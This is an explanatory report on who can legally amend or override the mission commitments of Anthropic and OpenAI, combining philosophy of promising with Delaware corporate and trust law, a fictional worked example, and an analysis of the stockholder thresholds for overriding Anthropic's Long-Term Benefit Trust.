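# Who can change an AI lab's mission: amendment and override clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

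## What it means to release a lab from its mission

Anthropic and OpenAI develop some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both commit to benefiting humanity in their founding legal documents. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that business into a company with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit still controls the company. Anthropic has been a for-profit company with a stated public purpose since 2021, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026.

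Depending on the document, stockholders, founders, directors, trustees, employees and state officials may have a say in changing a lab's founding documents, but humanity appointed none of them. If some of them vote to rewrite the lab's mission, the lab might be released from its old commitment, as a borrower is when the lender forgives a debt, or it might have broken its promise by a lawful procedure. Telling these outcomes apart requires a few ideas from the philosophy of promising and from company law.

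### Promisor, promisee and release

A release is an act by which the promisee, the person to whom a promise was made, frees the promisor, the person who made it. After that, the promisor does nothing wrong by not keeping the promise. For example, if you promise a friend a lift home after work and she later tells you she would rather walk, she has released you, and you can drive home alone.

Now suppose your friend still wants the lift, and your employer tells you to work until nine. You may have to stay, and may have a good excuse. But your employer cannot release you from the promise, and you owe your friend at least an explanation.

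The philosopher David Owens, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), makes the same point with a promised lift, which gives your friend the right to require you to drive her. H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law, described the promisee as having a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over one matter in the promisor's life, and held that only the parties to the promise have the right and the obligation it creates. T. M. Scanlon instead explains promises by the expectations that a promisor deliberately creates in someone who wants assurance. Like Hart, though, he leaves it to the promisee to release the promisor, since his principle requires the promisor to perform unless the promisee consents to non-performance.

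Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, adopts the view that to promise is to communicate an intention to take on an obligation by that very act. Telling a friend "I expect to drive past your house tonight" is therefore not a promise, even if the friend is counting on it. Many philosophers add that the promisee has to take up the promise in some way. Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which fails if the other person refuses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls those who cannot meet such a condition "problematic promisees", the standard example being the dead and the dying. Humanity seems to be a problematic promisee too, since most people alive have never accepted a promise from an AI lab, and a commitment to humanity's long-term benefit presumably extends to people not yet born.

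The person who benefits from a promise may not be the person it was made to. If you promise your friend that you will drive her father to the hospital, her father benefits, but on the usual view your friend, not her father, can release you. So even if we are sure that a lab has promised something for humanity's benefit, we still have to ask whom it made the promise to.

### Legal power, practical ability and moral authority

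Someone outside a promise can prevent it from being kept without changing the obligation. If you promised to drive a friend somewhere, your employer could stop you by taking your car keys, but you would still have the same obligation to your friend. Similarly, a chief executive who moved all of a company's computing power from safety research to products would stop part of the mission without changing anyone's duties.

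The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished four positions that lawyers call "rights": claim, privilege, power and immunity. His analysis is by far the most widely followed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*. *Rights* (Wenar 2020) explains a power as the ability to change one's own or another person's rights or duties. Stockholders who validly vote to rewrite a company's purpose exercise such a power, because the vote changes its directors' duties.

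Only the promisee, or someone the promisee has authorised, has the moral authority to release a promisor from a promise. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz counted the ability to impose or repeal duties at will as a "normative power", and thought that people or institutions have such a power only where it is valuable for them to have it. A legal power can exist without having that value. When founders draft a company's documents, they can give almost any group of stockholders the power to amend them, and the group's vote is valid if it follows the procedure.

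A variation on the lift example shows that the legal and moral questions can have different answers. Suppose your workplace runs a car-sharing scheme whose rules let the organiser cancel any booking, and the organiser cancels yours. Under the scheme, you no longer have to drive anyone. Whether you are released from your promise to your friend depends on whether she booked through the scheme and knew the rule. If you made the promise over lunch and she has never heard of the scheme, the cancellation doesn't release you from it.

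In this report, a person has a de facto release power if they can end a commitment without legal consequence, whether or not the promisee agreed. They may have this power because they can legally amend a document or because nobody is in a position to sue.

### What the two labs have committed to

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the purpose in the company's certificate of incorporation (a Delaware company's founding legal document) as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) looked up the earliest certificate and noted that it had the company developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions replaced that phrase.

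OpenAI's mission, as worded in its *Our structure*, is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit and the for-profit company have the same mission.

Many people read these sentences as promises. Before Anthropic's listing, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, described prioritising humanity's benefit as a commitment the company has made since its founding. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) traced the company's reputation to "the promise" that safe AI matters more to it than winning the commercial race. OpenAI's mission is sometimes described as a legal duty. Not For Private Gain's *An Open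 Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's plans to restructure, held that the organisation has "a legally enforceable duty to favor the interests of the public over investors".

Scanlon's theory gives this reading some support. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society. People who hear that from a developer want assurance that it will be careful. The developer knows this, and its public statements about its mission are at least partly meant to provide that assurance. This is close to the situation in which Scanlon thinks an obligation arises.

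Others see a statement of aims. Neither sentence has an addressee or contains "we promise" or similar words. OpenAI's verb is "ensure", but no company can guarantee an outcome for all of humanity. The OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, says more modestly that OpenAI will "attempt" to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, and will count its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to do so. OpenAI has also treated the wording as its own to revise, whereas a person who had made a promise could not change it without asking the promisee. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* recounts that "we rephrased our mission" around the time of the 2019 change in structure. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the versions in OpenAI's tax filings and finds that the latest one no longer mentions safety. Alnoor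 Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability who first noticed the omission, thinks that it will now be hard to hold OpenAI's boards to account for safety.

Vagueness is another reason not to read the mission as a promise. Experts the Associated Press consulted thought that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society. Google's motto "Don't Be Evil" is a precedent, since it appeared prominently in the company's 2004 prospectus but was never legally binding.

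The mission sentences by themselves look more like aims than promises, but some of the labs' related statements are much closer to promises. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company "will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe. This was a definite public commitment about the company's own conduct, made to people with an interest in it. OpenAI has gone further by signing an agreement with the California Attorney General, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). It names both parties and lists things that OpenAI will do, and neither party can terminate it without the other's written consent. It is therefore clear who the promisee is and how OpenAI can be released. But the attorney general signed on behalf of the people of California, who are about half of one percent of humanity.

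### The legal forms, and who can sue

The labs built their commitments from four legal devices, each with its own rules on who can go to court.

A nonprofit corporation has a purpose instead of owners, and its directors may not take a share of its earnings. OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI's structure, changed its name to OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. Under the California memorandum, its directors owe duties to the mission and to the nonprofit's "public beneficiaries". A state attorney general can sue to enforce the purpose on behalf of those beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identified them as "all of humanity". The attorney general is the closest thing either lab has to a legal representative for the promisee, though the voters of a single American state choose that official.

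A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the business under the OpenAI nonprofit, are both PBCs. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets a loose standard for this duty. A director meets it with any informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it, and owes no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

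The minimum stake needed to sue differs greatly between the two companies. OpenAI valued the nonprofit's 26% stake in OpenAI Group at about $130 billion in October 2025, which makes 2% of the company worth roughly $10 billion. Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion after its listing, so 2% would be over $20 billion, but because its shares now trade on an exchange, a $2 million stake is enough. A rich individual or a modest charity could afford that, though they would be suing as investors.

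Trustees of an ordinary trust look after property or powers for the good of particular people, while a purpose trust serves an aim. The Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) makes a purpose trust valid even though no identifiable person stands to benefit. According to the current text, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, an "enforcer" appointed by the trust's terms or a court can sue, but someone with only a general public interest has no right to ask the court to appoint one. This statute may not govern Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect most of the company's directors. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it called it a purpose trust under Delaware's common law, which is law made by judges. The place to check who can enforce the Trust is therefore the trust agreement, the contract that sets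 its powers.

Finally, a company can divide its stock into classes with different voting rights and different rights to money. The classes in Anthropic's October 2026 filing separate the two almost completely.

| Anthropic stock | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| Class F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
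| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| Class A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| Class N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

OpenAI Group also has Class N stock, but it serves a very different purpose. The nonprofit owns this stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. Holders of a class of stock can sue over the rights attached to it, and, as Anthropic wrote in 2023, only a corporation's stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue its directors.

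Two kinds of provision determine who can change these arrangements. An amendment clause sets out who may change a governing document, and by what vote or consent. For example, the article of OpenAI Group's certificate that contains the mission cannot change without the nonprofit's written approval. An override clause lets one body change or remove another body's powers without that other body's consent. Anthropic announced a set of override clauses together with the Trust and called them "failsafe" provisions. Under them, a large enough supermajority of stockholders (a required share of the votes above one half) could change the Trust and its powers even if the trustees objected.

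Stockholders and directors who use amendment and override clauses act within the law, and humanity has no vote under any of these clauses. This leaves open whether anyone other than the people a promise was made to has the authority to release the lab from it, or only the ability to break it.

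## How to find out who can change a commitment

A lab's own documents and about a dozen sections of Delaware law are usually enough to work out who can change a commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware companies, so Delaware's default rules apply wherever their documents don't cover an issue. The search has six steps, which are best done in order because each builds on the one before.

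### 1. Write the commitment down exactly

It helps to copy the sentence that states the commitment word for word, and to note which document it comes from and the date of that version. Paraphrases are often stronger than the original. For example, ABC News carried a description of Anthropic as committed to prioritising humanity's benefit, but §365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law only requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance that benefit against other interests. A company that gave humanity's benefit some weight, but less than profit, would break a promise to prioritise it and might still comply with §365.

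Section 102(a)(3) of the Delaware Code's *Formation* allows a certificate to give the company's purpose as any lawful activity. Every lawful activity then falls within the company's purposes, except where the certificate expressly limits them. A mission sentence next to such a clause gives the company a goal but doesn't rule out any lawful activity. If the commitment is a promise not to do something, a reader can check the certificate for an express limitation.

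### 2. Find the document that holds it

| Document | Who can normally change it | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Directors and stockholders together | Delaware's Secretary of State |
| Bylaws | Stockholders, and directors if the certificate allows it | Public if the company is listed, otherwise often private |
| Trust agreement | Whoever the agreement names | Often private |
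| Investor contract | The parties | Usually private |
| Agreement with a state | The parties | Often on the state's website |
| Published policy | The company's managers or directors | The company's website |

At least part of a PBC's mission is in its certificate (§362), but the powers that protect the mission may be in other documents. If the certificate lets a trust elect directors and the trust agreement determines who the trustees are, a change to either document can change who controls the board.

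Anthropic's outside lawyers applied the same set of amendment procedures to the trust agreement, the certificate and the main contracts between the company and the Trust, as Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Where a company has no common procedure, a reader has to check each document separately, because the easiest one to amend may matter most.

### 3. Find who may amend that document

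The basic rule for amending a certificate is §242 of the Delaware Code, *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*. The directors first adopt a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock, not just a majority of the votes cast, must then approve it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Section 242 allows a company to change its corporate purposes this way, so a mission has no special protection unless the company's documents provide some.

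Under §242(b)(2), a class of stock also gets a separate vote, even if its shares normally carry no vote, when an amendment would change the number or par value of its shares or change its powers, preferences or special rights for the worse. Rewriting a purpose clause does not normally do any of these things, so a class vote will rarely protect a mission directly. But it can protect the powers of those who oversee the mission. If a trust holds a class of stock that elects directors, the company cannot remove that right by amendment without the trust's approval.

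A certificate can also require a higher vote than the law does (§102(b)(4)). Under §242(b)(4), changing that requirement takes the same higher vote. Without this rule, a bare majority could delete an 85% requirement and then rewrite the purpose.

The old §363, in the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), required a vote of two thirds of the outstanding stock to turn an ordinary company into a PBC or a PBC into an ordinary company. Amendments that Delaware's governor signed on 16 July 2020 reduced this to a majority in both directions, as Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) noted. They also abolished the special appraisal rights that had let dissenting stockholders demand a court-determined price for their shares. The reform made it easier to give up PBC status as well as to adopt it, though the law firm Potter Anderson mentioned only adoption in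 the title of its announcement, *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). An ordinary §242 amendment is now enough to give up PBC status. In the current Delaware Code, §363 only stops nonprofits without stock from merging with PBCs.

The Delaware General Assembly amended §242 again in *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, effective 1 August 2026. The amendment concerns votes on the number of authorised shares and does not change the rules described here.

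In nonprofit corporations without stock, a majority of all the directors can amend the certificate by themselves unless it gives members a vote (§242(b)(3)), though a state attorney general also oversees those that are charities.

Delaware protects the purpose of a trust more strongly than the purpose of a company. Under §3541 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, the purpose of a charitable or noncharitable purpose trust can change in only two ways. The Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate and trust cases, can change the purpose if it becomes unlawful or the trust would no longer serve any purpose. Unless the trust agreement rules it out, §3342 also lets the living trustor (whoever set up the trust), all the trustees and all the beneficiaries agree in writing to change any term, even if the change violates a material purpose of the trust.

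Under §3556, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a purpose trust with no beneficiaries can be changed without beneficiary consent, but any enforcer then serving must agree. So if a company sets up a trust for humanity's benefit, the default rule lets the company, the trustees and any enforcers agree to change the trust's purpose without humanity's consent.

Trust agreements can depart from most of general trust law (§3303(a)), so the agreement's amendment clause is the first thing to read.

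### 4. Find who appoints and removes those people

Under §141(a) of the Delaware Code (*Directors and Officers*), the directors manage a company unless its certificate of incorporation gives their powers to someone else. Almost every formal change to a company starts with a board resolution, so whoever chooses the directors can usually block a change, even without enough votes to make one.

The power to remove directors matters as much as the power to elect them. In most companies, stockholders can remove a director at any time and for any reason, according to Thompson Hine's *Avoiding Tripwires*. The exceptions are companies with staggered boards, where stockholders normally need cause, and companies with cumulative voting, which protects directors elected by a minority. Directors cannot dismiss one another. In *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 case described in Mondaq's *Removal of Directors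 of a Delaware Corporation*, the Court of Chancery struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board.

The next step is to ask the same question about the people who do the appointing. If a trust elects the directors, the reader needs to know who chooses the trustees. If a founders' company holds the votes, the reader needs to know who belongs to it and what happens when a member leaves. The search ends with people nobody appoints, such as individual stockholders, or with a group that chooses its own successors.

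### 5. List the side routes

A company can lose a commitment without amending the clause that contains it. The approvals in this table are defaults, and a company's certificate of incorporation can require more.

| Route | Section | Default approval | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | §251 | Board and a majority of voting stock | The merger agreement can replace the certificate |
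| Conversion to another legal form or move to another state | §266 | Board and a majority of voting stock | A new founding document replaces the certificate |
| Sale of the business | §271 | Board and a majority of voting stock | The buyer gets the technology without the commitment |
| Dissolution | §275 | Board and a majority of voting stock, or all voting stockholders without the board | The company ends |
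| Expiry | §102 | None | A protection, or the company itself, ends on a set date or event |
| Share conversion | The certificate's own terms | None, if it is automatic | The votes attached to the shares change |

Under the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*, a merger agreement may rewrite the surviving company's entire certificate, and the new text takes effect automatically. Section 251 does not give any class of stock a separate vote like the one in §242. A clause that requires 85% approval to "amend" the purpose may therefore not cover a merger that replaces the whole certificate. Careful drafters add words such as "by merger, consolidation or otherwise", which are worth checking for.

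Directors of a PBC have more freedom to turn down a buyer than directors of other companies. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's offer, however unsuitable they thought him, because the price was so high. A PBC's directors can weigh other interests against the price, but they are not obliged to refuse.

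Section 251(g) lets a board use a merger to put a new holding company on top of the existing company without a stockholder vote. The holding company must start with the same directors and essentially the same certificate, which reduces the risk to a mission.

Conversion is easier to overlook. A Delaware corporation can become a limited liability company, or a corporation of another state, and attach the new governing document to its plan of conversion. If the company was incorporated before 1 August 2022, any restriction on mergers in its certificate also applies to conversions, unless the certificate expressly provides otherwise (§266(k)). If it was incorporated on or after that date, its certificate has to address conversions separately.

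The Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* contains the rules for selling or closing the business. A sale can leave the company's mission unchanged but the company with no AI to apply it to. Lenders are also a risk, because they don't need a stockholder vote to take assets that the company pledged as security (§272(b)).

A protection can expire without anyone's approval at the time. Most provisions of a certificate can depend on outside events (§102(d)), so a protection might lapse in a given year or when a founder's stake falls below 5%. Automatic share conversion can also shift voting power without approval. Founders' shares often carry extra votes that disappear when the founders sell, which raises everyone else's share of the vote.

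### 6. Find who could sue, and whether the document is public

To sue over balancing, stockholders must meet the §367 minimum, alone or together, of a 2% stake (or $2 million in a large listed company). Section 367 sets no minimum for a stockholder who claims that the company skipped a required vote.

Winning a lawsuit against directors may not bring much money. A company's certificate of incorporation can protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith (§102(b)(7)). Under §365(c), if a director has no conflict of interest, failing to balance competing interests properly does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose, unless the certificate provides otherwise.

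Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke any corporation's charter for abuse of its powers (§284). Revocation would be a drastic response to a change of mission, and it would be hard to call a purpose amendment an abuse if it followed the statutory procedure.

For a purpose trust, the question is who can sue to enforce it. The trust agreement can give one person the exclusive right to sue (§3556(3)). The trustor can also sue, and can name other people to enforce the trust, including people who are not yet born (§3303(b)). A lab could therefore use a trust to give future generations a representative in court. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trust agreement instead lets the company sue, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. These lawyers cite §3556 as the authority for this arrangement, although Anthropic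 has called its Trust a common-law trust. Delaware's Trust Act 2025 has since revised that section, according to Northern Trust's *Delaware Trusts Whitepaper*.

The last step is to check whether outsiders can read the document. Anyone can get a certificate of incorporation from Delaware, but a private company can keep its trust agreement and investor contracts confidential. A PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders, unless its certificate or bylaws require publication (§366). If a document is unavailable, the answer for that step is "unknown", since the document may lack the usual protections.

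### A worked example

Larkfield AI, PBC is a fictional company, incorporated in Delaware in 2023 and not listed on any exchange. It has 100 million shares, plus one share owned by a purpose trust.

| Class | Holder | Shares | Votes on general matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors | 40 million | 40 million |
| B | Two founders | 6 million | 60 million |
| C | A cloud-computing partner | 54 million | None |
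| P | The trust | 1 | None, but it elects and removes three of the five directors |

Article 3 of Larkfield's certificate commits it "to develop AI for the benefit of all people" (steps 1 and 2). Article 9 requires 85% of all votes to change article 3, "whether by amendment or by merger" (step 3). The founders have 60 million votes and would need another 25 million, which is five eighths of the investors' votes. Any group with more than 15 million votes can block the change. The board also has to propose the change, and the trust chooses most of the board.

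The trustees choose their own successors (step 4), but an override clause in the trust agreement lets stockholders with two thirds of the votes change how trustees are appointed without the trustees' consent. To reach two thirds, the founders need only 6,666,667 more votes, or one sixth of the investors' votes. Section 3541 would probably not stop them, because the trust's purpose would stay the same.

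Article 9 covers amendments and mergers but not conversions (step 5), and §266(k) does not extend it to conversions because Larkfield was formed in 2023. The company can therefore become a corporation of another state, with a new charter that leaves out article 3, if the board and a simple majority of the votes approve.

The founders can therefore proceed as follows:

1. They persuade one sixth of the investors to join them in using the override clause, and give stockholders the power to appoint trustees.
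2. They appoint new trustees, who replace the trust's three directors.
3. The new board proposes a conversion, and the founders approve it with their own 60 million votes.

These steps remove the commitment without anyone needing 85%. The purpose was only as safe as the two-thirds clause in the trust agreement. It may soon be less safe, because under Larkfield's certificate the trust's share expires on 1 January 2031. From then on, the founders will elect the whole board and can carry out the conversion without anyone else's help.

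Step 6 is to check who could sue. To sue over the mission, shareholders would need a 2% stake in Larkfield, and at $50 a share that stake costs $100 million. If the company were listed, 40,000 shares would be enough. Investors might also claim that the founders had treated them unfairly in the conversion, but that claim would be about their money, not the mission. New trustees who helped to remove the purpose might well be in breach of the trust, but only Larkfield can enforce the trust agreement, and the founders' new board would decide whether it sues. The founders and a sixth of the investors therefore have a de facto power to release Larkfield from a promise made for the benefit of all people.

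### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to read only the certificate. Larkfield's trust agreement is private, so someone who ordered the certificate from Delaware would find the 85% rule but have no way of knowing about the override clause. They would miss even the gap for conversions unless they compared article 9 with §266.

Non-voting shares are also easy to count by mistake. The cloud-computing partner owns 54% of Larkfield's stock but has no vote on the purpose, while the founders own 6% and have 60% of the votes. Non-voting shares do count toward the 2% of outstanding shares that §367 requires for a suit over balancing. The vote count also needs redoing whenever shares convert. If Larkfield's founders sold all their stock and it converted to ordinary one-vote shares, the total would fall to 46 million votes. Today's investors would then have 87% of them, enough to meet the 85%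 requirement on their own.

Finally, people overlook the power to appoint directors. Larkfield's trust owns one share out of 100 million and has no general vote, so it would not appear on a list of the largest stockholders. But while its trustees remain independent, the directors they appoint can refuse to propose an amendment, a merger or a conversion, and the founders, with 60 million votes, cannot force them to propose one.

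## Anthropic's trust and the stockholder supermajority, 2023 to 2026

A large enough group of stockholders can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, a weakness it shares with Larkfield's fictional trust. The trust agreement was private for three years, so outsiders who wanted to know how large that group had to be could only compare two short descriptions with the certificates of incorporation filed in Delaware.

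### How Anthropic set up the Trust

In 2021, the documents for Anthropic's Series A funding round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic worked with outside lawyers to look for weaknesses in the design. At the close of its Series C round in 2023, Anthropic amended its certificate to create Class T stock for the Trust alone, according to its announcement.

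The stock's power to elect and remove directors grew in stages. The trustees started with one of five seats and would gain a second and then a third as time passed or the company raised more money, giving them a majority within four years. Anthropic said the stages left room to correct an experimental structure. It also said that a young company may work best with few people to consult, while checks matter more once its effects on society grow.

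The trustees also get advance notice of some major decisions. From July 2024, for example, Anthropic had to tell them five days before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the trustees time to act through the directors they elect. They can also request information and resources from the company, though according to Morley and colleagues it may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

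Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026 after the Trust appointed him (Anthropic, 2026). Stockholders and people outside the company have no regular vote on who becomes a trustee.

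### Three ways to change it

A body that chooses its own members can be hard to correct from outside. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped to design the Trust, described three ways to make changes that materially affect it or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
- The trustees and the directors agree to it, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of the board.
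- A supermajority of stockholders approves it, with or without the trustees.

The time limit on agreements between trustees and directors makes sense because, once the trustees choose most of the directors, they would be negotiating largely with people they had appointed and could remove. The trustees gained that power in November 2024, so stockholders have had to take part in every such change since then.

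The lawyers called the supermajority route a failsafe that protects stockholders' interests against the trustees' actions. Anthropic's announcement instead emphasised the risk that the company had designed the Trust badly. Anthropic wrote that it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try", and it expected to make most adjustments with the trustees' agreement.

Both are good reasons for some kind of override. Five people who pick their own successors might quarrel, lose interest or start using their power for something other than the mission, and without an override nobody could replace them. But the clause doesn't limit stockholders to cases like these. If the trustees elected directors who held back a profitable model because they thought it was dangerous, stockholders who considered this a mistake could also use the override. The main safeguard against misuse is the size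 of the supermajority, which Anthropic designed to increase as the company gained experience with the Trust and the stakes grew.

### The 75% and 85% thresholds

Neither description gave a number. In June 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, obtained the certificate from Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) quotes its definition of the "Transfer Approval Threshold", which stockholders have to reach to change the parts of the certificate that set out the Trust's powers.

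Stockholders can do so either through a single vote of all stock with general voting rights or through separate votes by the founders, the Series A investors and the other investors with voting preferred stock (the class of stock that investors in private companies usually buy). The requirements rose a year after the Trust gained its board majority.

| Who votes | Needed before November 2025 | Enough to block | Needed from November 2025 | Enough to block |
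|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single vote: all stock with a general vote | 75% | More than 25% | 85% | More than 15% |
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | A majority | Half | 75% | More than 25% |
| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock | A majority | Half | 50% | More than half |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | A majority | Half | 75% | More than 25% |

The timing depended on how fast Anthropic raised money. Under the rule quoted in a comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the last stage of the Trust's growth would come on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. It came in November 2024, so the board must have made that determination around March 2024. Fast fundraising therefore brought forward both the Trust's majority and the 85% requirement by two and a half years.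 The March 2025 certificate kept these figures.

Anyone who wants to stop a change has to block both paths. The real division of votes was not public, so suppose for illustration that the founders have 20 of every 100 votes, the Series A investors 10, the other preferred investors 50, and employees and other holders of common stock 20. From November 2025, a change needs 85 votes under the single vote but only 57.5 under the separate votes: 15 from the founders, 5 from Series A and 37.5 from the other preferred investors. Before then, slightly more than 40 would have been enough under the separate votes.

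In this example, the employees and other common stockholders could block the single vote with their 20 votes, but they have no part in the separate votes and couldn't stop a change made that way. One later investor with 16 votes could block both, because those votes are more than 15% of the total and 32% of the preferred stock outside Series A. The founders could also block both if at least 16 of their 20 votes were against the change.

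The separate votes also give the Series A investors a veto over that path, although they may hold only a small share of the company. Their investment documents provided for the committee that became the Trust, which may be why Anthropic gave them a separate vote. The requirement for their vote is the only one that didn't rise in November 2025.

### Why non-voting stock matters

The threshold excludes votes attached to Class T stock, so the Trust cannot use its own shares to block a change. It also excludes non-voting preferred stock, which has a larger effect because some of Anthropic's biggest investors hold non-voting shares. Stein-Perlman had worried that Amazon and Google could supply much of the supermajority. By late 2025 it was public that neither company held voting shares.

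Two large investors with commercial reasons to want faster growth therefore couldn't vote either to override the Trust or to protect it. Excluding their shares concentrates power among the remaining holders. If 40% of a company's stock had no vote, 85% of the votes would represent 51% of all the stock, and holders of slightly more than 9% of all the stock could block an override.

Voting proportions can change without any amendment. For example, under the share classes created for the listing, non-voting stock generally gains a vote when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus. Working out who can reach or block a threshold therefore requires a current list of voting holders, and a list of the largest investors is a poor substitute.

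### Where the override is

Stein-Perlman found that changing the Trust's part of the certificate required approval from at least 75% of the board, in addition to the stockholder threshold. On a board of five, that means four directors. While the Trust elected only one director, the other four could give the board's approval without the Trust's director. After the Trust gained a second seat in July 2024, its two directors could block an amendment if the Trust filled both seats and they voted together.

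This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of an override that doesn't need the trustees' consent. If directors whom the trustees can remove must approve the change, the trustees have strong indirect influence over it. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's description would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to this part of the certificate, and suggested it might refer to the trust agreement.

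A later reading of the certificate sharpens the conflict. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the version that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, shortly before its listing, and found no provision that would let other stockholders override the Trust. The certificate allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary common stock, which would end the Trust's special power to elect directors, but only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any mechanism for dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement.

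Stein-Perlman had noticed something similar in the earlier version. Read literally, one clause kept Class T in existence until the Trust chose to convert it, and another prevented Anthropic from disempowering the Trust as long as Class T existed. He called this reading "crazy" and suspected he had misunderstood the document, because a different article appeared to let stockholders and directors amend the same powers.

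The literal reading seems less strange in light of Delaware's default rules. Under §242(b)(2), which provides for a class vote, the Trust would have to approve a certificate amendment that took away its right to elect directors, even if 85% of the other votes and most of the board favoured it.

The sources may therefore all be right. A supermajority could use an override clause in the trust agreement to change how trustees are appointed, and then appoint people who agree with it. The new trustees could consent to converting Class T, or elect directors who would propose other amendments. The certificate would still require the Trust's consent at every step, but the new trustees would be the ones giving it. In the fictional Larkfield example, the founders took over their company in much the same way.

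This explanation is an inference, and some parts of it have stronger evidence than others. Morley and colleagues had drafted the documents, so their statement is the best evidence that an override existed, but they didn't publish the clause or its threshold. The shared amendment procedures they described suggest that the percentages in the certificate also applied to the trust agreement. Stein-Perlman published the wording of the threshold, but he had no access to the trust agreement and warned that he lacked the background to spot a hidden loophole. loops showed that one document contained no override, but relied on Anthropic's assurance that one existed to infer where it must be.

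The trust agreement could settle the question, but the rules governing the Trust were still undisclosed on 22 October 2026, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. Anthropic filed its prospectus four days later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists 33 exhibits, including the trust agreement and the founders' agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, an arrangement that depends on the new share classes.

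### Whether the Trust was powerless

Before he had seen the certificate, Stein-Perlman argued that the Trust might be powerless. Stockholders could apparently overrule it, and nobody outside the company knew what percentage of the vote that required or who held the votes. Even if stockholders never used this power, the trustees might avoid decisions that could provoke them. He also thought Anthropic's silence was a bad sign, because publishing the percentage would do the company little harm unless the figure was embarrassing.

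The certificate's 85% requirement was high. The separate votes could succeed with fewer votes overall, but they needed broad support from the founders and from two groups of investors. After looking into who held which shares, Stein-Perlman tentatively described the threshold as "super reasonable", though he couldn't work out the holdings from public information. These rules gave the Trust considerable protection against the founders or the investors acting alone, but much less if the founders and most of the investors agreed.

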